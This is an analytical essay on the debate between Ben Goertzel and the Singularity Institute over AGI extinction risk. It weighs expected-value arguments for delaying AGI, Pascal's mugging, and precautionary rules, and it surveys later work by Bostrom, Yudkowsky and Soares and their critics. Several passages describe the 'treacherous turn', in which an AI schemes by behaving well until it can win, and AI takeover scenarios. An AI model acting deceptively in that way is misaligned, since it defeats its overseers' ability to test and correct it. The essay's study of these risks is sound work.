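The number of people who die every day is a serious reason not to delay building AGI over a very small risk, but it does little to justify ignoring a risk of 10%.

The calculation generously assumes that AGI would end all death the moment it arrived, which is more than Goertzel claimed. If AGI would prevent only half of all deaths, a 1% risk justifies a delay of 30 months. The calculation is also generous in assuming that waiting removes the whole risk. If 15 months of work only cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the delay loses twice as many lives as it saves. If a careless rival builds an AGI in the meantime, the delay may save no lives.

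It also counts every death equally. People who die during a delay are older than average, so they would lose fewer years of life than most victims of an extinction if AGI cured a few diseases without stopping ageing. This difference would matter much less if AGI stopped ageing.

In the last row of the table, the wait is 113 years. By then, nearly everyone who was alive in 2010 would be dead even if no one had built an AGI. Waiting that long can't save those people, which is a problem if they are the only ones you care about.

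Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, built his argument on this fact. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and he rejected the comparison with Russian roulette because people who don't play roulette aren't already dying. He supposed that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, because medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, then launching increases life expectancy if:

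(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would drop to 33%.

The 97% figure assumes a choice between launching now and never launching, so it doesn't mean people should launch at that risk if waiting would make AGI safer. When Bostrom allowed the risk to fall over time, the best delay was usually less than ten years. It was longer if the risk started very high and fell slowly, and in the most extreme cases the best choice was never to launch. Under many of the assumptions he tried, he recommended moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

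In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Averages can hide disagreements between the people who would bear the risk. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's formula, someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, but someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. The average doesn't settle whether the older person may gamble with the younger one's life.

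A builder may also accept more risk than everyone else would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to take even bigger risks. Better safety techniques can therefore sometimes increase the danger. For example, if a builder will launch at a 5% risk but not at 8%, a technique that cuts the risk from 8% to 4% exposes everyone to a 4% risk they wouldn't otherwise have faced.

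### If future people count

All these calculations leave out people who don't exist yet. Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a short delay might prevent hardly any. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and each counts as much as someone alive today. A 1% risk of extinction is then an expected loss of 10 billion future lives, about as many as 183 years of deaths at the 2010 rate. If civilization could last a billion years, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 10 million years.

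Bostrom made this argument in another 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", where he estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He hasn't necessarily changed his mind since, because the 2026 paper deliberately covers only existing people. In the version he posted on a forum, he stressed that finding the best timeline overall would mean considering other important factors too. A reading group's summary of his 2014 book, *Superintelligence 27*, also lists the point that caring only about existing people favours speed.

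You might reject the calculation because you don't think failing to create a happy person is as bad as killing one. But even if you accept it, it doesn't always favour waiting. Goertzel thought AGI could protect people from other technologies that might destroy them. Suppose each year without AGI carries a 0.1% chance of extinction from something AGI would have prevented. After about ten years, a delay that removes a 1% risk of extinction from AGI has added as much risk as it removed. Counting the trillion future people doesn't change this, because either kind of extinction would prevent them from existing. If future people count for far more than existing ones, whether to wait depends almost entirely on whether waiting lowers the *total* risk of extinction.

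In his 2015 review, Goertzel noted that timing matters differently under these two views. Whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300 mattered a lot to him personally, because he could expect to live only to the earlier date. For humanity as a whole, he thought a delay of a few centuries might not matter much, if people could get through them safely without AGI.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. In a modern version called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if you refuse. You don't believe the stranger, but if you multiply the number of deaths by the tiny probability that the threat is real, the stranger can always name a number large enough that the expected deaths outweigh the loss of your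 wallet.

A reader in the *Ben Goertzel* thread responded to the calculation in utilons with "Ah, Pascal's wager." Someone else replied that Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging single out one absurdly unlikely outcome and ignore all the others that are about as unlikely. A 1% chance is different, they said, because "1% chances actually happen pretty often". This is a good reply, since an engineer would be right to refuse to open a bridge that had a 1% chance of collapsing.

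But an engineer can usually explain where a 1% estimate comes from, while the commenter who used 1% for AGI hadn't derived it from anything. One critic in the thread complained that estimates like this depended very little on evidence, so the two sides were just comparing the opinions they started with.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, developed this objection in a 2012 blog post, "Pascal's Scams". He warned against movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. He argued that, unlike the known odds of a lottery, a low estimate in real life usually reflects poor evidence. You therefore can't tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a billion, and a little new evidence might change your estimate completely.

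If the probability is really one in a billion rather than 1%, the expected loss among people alive in 2010 falls from 69 million lives to about seven. But poor evidence doesn't show that the probability is low, and it could also be 20%. Szabo's argument is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but it doesn't show that Goertzel's project was safe enough. To show that, Goertzel needed some reason to think the risk was low, and he had written that he had no strong sense of how a hard takeoff from an AGI like his would turn out.

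Someone in the thread compared the dispute to an argument about climate change. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had proved what he called the "dismal theorem", about disasters whose probabilities are uncertain. If you don't know which of many probability distributions is right, you can average over them. The average can give extreme disasters much more weight than a typical distribution does, and in Weitzman's model the weight is so great that the expected loss is infinite.

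For example, suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing $2, a 1/4 chance of losing $4, a 1/8 chance of losing $8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite, although you will probably lose $4 or less. If the expected loss from a disaster is infinite, you can't use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Weitzman concluded, as the commenter put it, that people should spend "more than we're doing".

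According to the same commenter, the writer Jim Manzi objected that this argument was only an elaborate version of the precautionary principle. If more uncertainty always justifies more spending, someone who knew nothing should spend everything on the least understood danger imaginable. The commenter thought the same argument could justify precautions against murderous aliens or killer vacuum cleaners, and preferred to justify precautions by ordinary costs and benefits, as people can for asteroid defence.

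Another reader called uncertainty "a red herring", arguing that Weitzman got his result by treating death as infinitely bad, and that you could avoid it by limiting how much you would sacrifice for future generations. Someone else asked whether anyone at the institute had argued from uncertainty, having had the impression that the institute claimed good reasons for thinking Friendliness was hard. The first commenter conceded the point. So Manzi's objection applies to people who fall back on "we can't rule it out", but the original Scary Idea was a claim to *know* something about the danger, and its supporters needed to defend it with evidence.

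### Precaution and proaction

How much evidence you need also depends on what you want people to do. One reader in the thread pointed out that people should look for killer asteroids even without evidence that one is coming. That is a good argument for paying a few people to study AI ethics, which costs little and stops nobody from doing anything else, but a much weaker one for stopping all work on AGI. Another commenter made this distinction, tentatively supporting theoretical work on human preferences but doubting the value of campaigning against AI research.

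When neither side has much evidence, a rule can help settle who has to provide it. In his 2015 review, Goertzel contrasted two such rules, both taken from Max More, a founding philosopher of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits. Under the precautionary principle, once scientific investigation finds a plausible risk, society has a duty to protect the public and may relax the protections only if later findings strongly support doing so. Under More's proactionary principle, freedom to innovate is highly valuable, and anyone who wants to restrict it should rely on available science instead of popular perception, count the opportunities lost as well as the harms avoided, and keep restrictions proportionate to the probability and size of the impact.

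Goertzel preferred More's principle. He joked that a caveman might have opposed farming because it could kill everybody, and would probably have been right that it could. He described Yudkowsky as explicitly precautionary because Yudkowsky had decided not to build an AGI, or even outline a design in detail, until he was fully convinced that he could avoid the existential risk.

The precautionary principle might not have stopped Goertzel's project in 2010, since the case against it rested more on arguments and thought experiments than on scientific findings. If those arguments established a plausible risk, he would have needed safeguards before building his AGI toddler, and strong evidence of safety before removing them. But he expected to get that evidence by building and studying early AGIs, so a strict version of the principle would have barred the experiments he needed to satisfy it. A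 looser version could have let him run weak systems under close control, with an agreed point at which he had to stop.

Under More's principle, Goertzel could have started, and his critics would have had to justify any restriction. But he couldn't have ignored them, because impacts have to be weighed by size as well as probability, and human extinction is about as large as an impact can be. Goertzel acknowledged that Bostrom might use this to justify extreme measures even if a bad outcome wasn't very probable. A 1% risk supported by decent evidence could therefore have justified serious restrictions under either rule.

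The rules would probably have differed most over his plan to work in the open. If he published code that later turned out to be dangerous, he couldn't take it back from everyone who had copied it. A precautionary regulator would have wanted evidence of safety before he released each new version. A proactionary one would have let him publish unless someone could show that the danger outweighed what other researchers might learn from the code, including how to make it safer.

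## Did the Singularity Institute ever set out the argument Goertzel asked for?

Goertzel complained in his 2010 post that he had "not yet seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea laid out anywhere". He asked readers to send him a link if he was wrong and promised to revise the post if they did, but nobody had one that met his request. Over the next four years, the institute and Bostrom published large parts of the argument, but the institute's own papers were mostly about takeoffs, which Goertzel partly believed in. The institute didn't publish its book-length case that a superintelligence would kill everyone until 2025.

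Goertzel also wrote a mock dialogue showing how he said his discussions with people from the institute almost always went. A supporter tells him that a human-level AGI based on OpenCog, without a provably Friendly design, will almost surely kill everyone. When Goertzel asks why, the supporter says the argument is really complex, but that he should understand it if he reads Less Wrong. Goertzel says he has read it and asks where to find a formal, systematic version. The supporter says there isn't one, because nobody who knows the argument has had time to spell it out.

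This is a caricature, but a forum user called XiXiDu had a similar experience a few months earlier. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), XiXiDu asked what data lay behind the institute's estimates and compared its reasoning to a castle in the air. Yudkowsky recommended, among other things, his debate with Hanson about takeoffs and a book on nanotechnology. He left other readers to find the links because he was busy preparing for the Singularity Summit. He also said that a rapid takeoff was the conclusion of many "disjunctive lines of reasoning", meaning separate arguments that could each support it. That would make the conclusion harder to refute, but without a list of those arguments, a critic who refutes one can't tell how many are left.

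### What commenters offered instead

In the *Ben Goertzel* thread, a commenter suggested that the institute could disprove the complaint by posting a single link to a well-structured argument, and that if no such argument existed, writing one should be a priority. Someone offered Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk as the closest match. Another reader objected that the chapter was 44 pages long with no index, and found little in it that resembled the argument Goertzel wanted.

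The other suggestion was *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky listed his positions "without justifying them" so that he and Hanson could work out what they disagreed about. The person who suggested it admitted that it wasn't what Goertzel was looking for, as is clear from the title.

It is still a clear statement of what Yudkowsky believed. He expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insights would build an unfriendly AI that improved itself haphazardly. Its values might drift until it was clever enough to guarantee that further improvements wouldn't change them, and would then stay fixed forever. The mention of drift gives Goertzel's summary some support, because a commenter had accused him of overemphasizing drift when he described the fragility of human value.

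Yudkowsky also wrote that his argument would work even if the takeoff lasted two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". The slower version of his argument therefore seems to need an extra premise about secrecy, or some other reason why people wouldn't intervene.

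Another commenter recommended a two-page paper that Kaj Sotala had published at a 2010 conference, about how an AGI might go from mostly harmless to a threat to civilization. Sotala said in the thread that the paper covered ways for an AGI to become more powerful than humanity, and that what an AGI would want was a separate issue. The paper therefore corresponds to Goertzel's premise about takeoffs and could support only that part of the argument.

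Someone else posted a list of links. A reader who had been through nearly all of them said they were about as consistent with one another as the Bible, and predicted that supporters would say no one could judge the argument without reading them all. The reader wanted the institute to recruit an opponent and develop the argument and the counterargument side by side. By October 31, two days after Goertzel's post, another commenter had concluded that the document Goertzel wanted didn't exist.

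### XiXiDu's list

On 1 November, XiXiDu described what such a document should contain in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010). XiXiDu wanted the institute to show how it had decided to make Friendly AI its top priority, including its probabilities and how it had arrived at them. The paper was supposed to cover:

- how the risk from AI compares with other threats to humanity's existence
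- what harm slowing down AI research might do
- how likely a takeoff is, compared with gradual and controllable development
- how likely an AGI is to be unfriendly, rather than friendly or unable to decide to do anything
- whether a superhuman intelligence would be dangerous without technologies such as advanced nanotechnology
- whether anyone can build a provably safe AGI
- why most AI scientists disagreed with the institute, as did critics who knew its views well
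- why we see no sign of AIs from other planets

XiXiDu also wanted to know exactly what the institute expected AGI researchers to do, and why.

XiXiDu argued that if civilizations often built AIs that turned everything into paperclips, we should see traces of them in the sky. But a friendly AGI might also spread across galaxies and leave traces, so the lack of them gives us little evidence about whether an AGI would be friendly. It may mean that technological civilizations are rare, or that they usually die out before building an AGI.

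One commenter thought XiXiDu was bound to be disappointed, because there would be no data on AGI disasters until the danger had either passed or killed us. XiXiDu replied that the institute didn't have to defend particular numbers, as long as it gave people a formula they could use with their own. Another commenter objected that putting a made-up number through a formula only produces another made-up number. That is true, but people can still use the formula to find where they disagree. If two people get 5% and 60%, and differ only about the chance of a takeoff, they can focus their argument on that.

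Goertzel supported formalizing the argument, and predicted that its conclusion would be too uncertain to support either the Scary Idea or complacency. But if you think the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 90%, your overall probability of extinction is about 45%, which is too low to call "highly likely" but far too high for complacency. So a formal argument with a very uncertain conclusion could still be a strong reason to stop.

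A commenter with no connection to the institute thought the argument was simple enough to write out on the spot. The commenter argued that if an AI is as smart as a human and can improve itself, it will do so whenever that helps its goals. Each improved version will do the same until the AI is far smarter than people. It will find some way to turn its intelligence into power, and people can't control something they can't predict. It will care only about what its programmers put into it, so it may trample us without noticing, just as we step on ants.

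This is a reasonable sketch, but an AI with good reason to improve itself might still find further improvements too difficult. Ants are also a poor example of extinction, since people have always stepped on them and they are still abundant.

The commenter attributed most people's rejection of the argument to cognitive biases. Goertzel replied that believers were more likely to be the biased ones, because they feared the unknown and enjoyed belonging to a self-congratulatory group. Neither accusation is evidence about AGI. Goertzel also wrote that he strongly suspected a hard takeoff was "extremely likely" once an AGI was as good as a smart human computer scientist, unless someone had given it goals that worked against one. He admitted that he had no compelling argument for this.

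That goes well beyond his post, and it means more evidence for takeoffs wouldn't have done much to change his mind about the Scary Idea. He needed a reason to think that a takeoff from an AGI like his would probably end in disaster.

### Goertzel and the institute talk directly

On 20 April 2011, H+ Magazine published Goertzel's interview with Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director. Anissimov said people underestimate superintelligence because they imagine humanity as some kind of optimum, when we are "among the stupidest possible species smart enough to launch a civilization".

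A reader in the forum discussion *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* asked how Anissimov could know this from a sample of one. Another pointed out that *Homo erectus* and several other human species had failed to launch a civilization, which is relevant data. If Anissimov was right, there is a lot of room for minds above ours, but that doesn't show how fast an AGI would reach that level.

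Anissimov also asked whether you would rather base your AI on Hitler or Gandhi. The reader who had asked about the sample thought this understated the danger, because the space of possible minds is large and the worst case would look more like Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monstrous alien god. But the question fits Goertzel's position, since it assumes that builders can choose what kind of mind to imitate.

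They also discussed Goertzel's AGI Nanny. The same reader thought Anissimov was right to challenge Goertzel's certainty that he could design one that worked. But the reader agreed with Goertzel that a nanny would probably take less understanding to build than a full Friendly AI, which has to keep its goals stable while it rewrites itself.

In 2012, Muehlhauser partly accepted the complaint about the institute's writing. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, showed him a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique. Muehlhauser replied that its criticisms were generally either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and that he was working on both problems.

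One result of that work was *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), which Muehlhauser wrote with Anna Salamon. They reviewed the evidence for three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

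Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote mostly about Goertzel's premise about takeoffs. They described the advantages a digital mind would have over a brain, such as the ability to copy itself and edit its own code. They relied on instrumental convergence, so they didn't have to assume that anyone would draw a mind at random. For the complexity of human values, they relied largely on earlier work. They didn't try to show that every AGI without a proof of Friendliness would very probably be lethal, and "could destroy" means only that destruction is possible, which Goertzel had never denied.

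In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel seemed happy to accept the claims about an intelligence explosion, and called the one about its possible effects "almost obvious". This confused a reader, who asked whether he was nearly certain that his own AGI would set off the good kind of explosion, or whether he accepted a significant chance of destroying everything we value without understanding why anyone might be alarmed.

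Goertzel could avoid both options, because an explosion from an unproven design isn't necessarily uncontrolled. He thought people could raise and study an AGI well enough to make a good outcome reasonably likely, even without a proof. He still rejected the claim that this would almost surely fail. But the reader was right to press him, since he had given no estimate of how often it would fail.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* also covers instrumental convergence. Goertzel didn't think the usefulness of certain means justified Bostrom's prediction that many intelligent agents would pursue them. A reader wanted him to be more specific about his objection.

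Someone else argued that evolution tends to produce large cooperative systems, so arbitrary goals tend not to evolve. Another commenter replied that without a specific argument of this sort, there was no reason to believe intelligence comes with any particular goals. Readers were now asking Goertzel's side for the kind of careful argument he had asked the institute for.

Another reader found it strange that people kept saying nobody had written the argument down, and gave a short version. In this version, a hard takeoff quickly makes an AI as powerful as a god, and its goals become permanent in the process. Unless those goals include every value that matters to humans, the results will be horrible. An AI has little or no chance of arriving at such goals unless someone programs them precisely.

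This is clearer than Goertzel's reconstruction, but its requirement to include every value goes further than Yudkowsky's claim. If some omissions are survivable, the argument needs an estimate of how likely builders are to make a fatal one.

### A report and a book

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) connected the takeoff to the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the complexity of human values. Together, these come close to the argument Goertzel had asked for, and they improve on his premise about random minds because they don't assume that an AGI's mind is picked at random. But Yudkowsky mostly stated the theses about goals and values briefly, and focused the report on how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He treated this as an open problem that researchers should try to model. He also didn't derive a probability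 of disaster for an AGI built without a proof of safety.

Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted the report in a book with their 2008 debate, a transcript of a 2011 debate and a summary by Sotala. This made all of it available at a single link, but the book is more than 700 pages long.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued for something like each of Goertzel's premises. On takeoffs, he used a simple formula:

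rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI does all the work itself, so that its optimization power rises with its intelligence. It starts with an intelligence of 1 and gains 1 in the first year. If recalcitrance stays the same, it gains 2 in the second year and 4 in the third, and reaches 1,024 after ten years. If recalcitrance rises in step with its intelligence, it gains 1 every year and reaches only 11 after ten years. Bostrom thought a takeoff would probably be explosive, but the formula doesn't show which case is more realistic.

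He also gave a reason to expect real builders to give an AI bad goals. A simple goal, such as calculating the digits of π, is much easier to program than a humane one, so programmers who mainly want to get their AI working might choose it. To illustrate the fragility of value, he imagined an AI whose goal is to make people smile, and which paralyses their faces into permanent grins. In both examples someone writes a goal into the AI, while Goertzel hoped to teach it one.

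Bostrom's most serious challenge to Goertzel was the "treacherous turn", in which an unfriendly AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Carlsmith later worried about similar AIs, which he called schemers. An AGI toddler might be too simple-minded to keep up the pretense, so Goertzel could still learn something from early systems, but his results would become less trustworthy as the systems became cleverer.

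Bostrom covered more of XiXiDu's list than the institute had. He compared slow and fast takeoffs, explained how a superintelligence might invent the technologies it needed, and discussed whether people should try to slow some technologies down. He didn't give a formula for calculating the probability of extinction from all this, or claim that only a proof could make an AGI safe.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) treated the book as a reason to give the subject serious attention, a more modest conclusion than the Scary Idea.

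### The argument in 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This claim is more confident than the Scary Idea as Goertzel stated it, but narrower, because his version covered *all* progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design.

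They argued that developers grow an AI through training instead of designing its behaviour piece by piece, and that training can leave it with preferences nobody intended. This argument doesn't depend on picking a mind at random from all possible designs. They compared training with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. A superintelligence with equally odd preferences would have little use for us. They also thought that people would get only one try, because methods that had worked on weak AIs would have to work the first time on an AI able to kill everyone.

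This argument covers what happens when people try to build something good, which Goertzel's reconstruction did not. The comparison with evolution is less persuasive as a reason for near-certainty, because developers can look at an AI's behaviour and change how they train it. How much that helps depends on whether they can spot a bad preference before the AI becomes too powerful to correct.

In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu answered the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and critics had told them their work would destroy the world. They complained that there was no standard argument to respond to. They thought the book came closest to one, but objected that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on parables and analogies, didn't state their premises clearly, and offered no theory that data could prove wrong.

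Goertzel had made much the same complaint 15 years earlier. Barnett and his colleagues have a commercial interest in rejecting the argument, but that doesn't make them wrong about how it is written. Someone who says that a company's work will kill everyone should be able to list the steps in the argument and say what evidence would count against each.

They were less fair in saying that no standard argument existed. Earlier in 2025, the institute had published the essay *The Problem*, which argues that AI won't stop at the human level, that superhuman AIs will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be wrong, and that building such AIs would be lethally dangerous. Critics can attack any of these steps. Other people who worry about AI may prefer different arguments, but that disagreement doesn't make the conclusion false.

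Yudkowsky and Soares also answered the demand for testable predictions by arguing that some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. It would also be unreasonable to demand a test of the whole argument, because confirming it would require everyone to die.

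But we can be sure about the ice because people have watched a lot of it melt, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. The evidence has to come from the separate steps of the argument, and researchers can already test the step about wrong goals on existing AIs. The agent that ignored the coin and the language model that turned malicious after learning to write insecure code show that training can go wrong in ways nobody intended, but not that it very probably will in a superintelligence.
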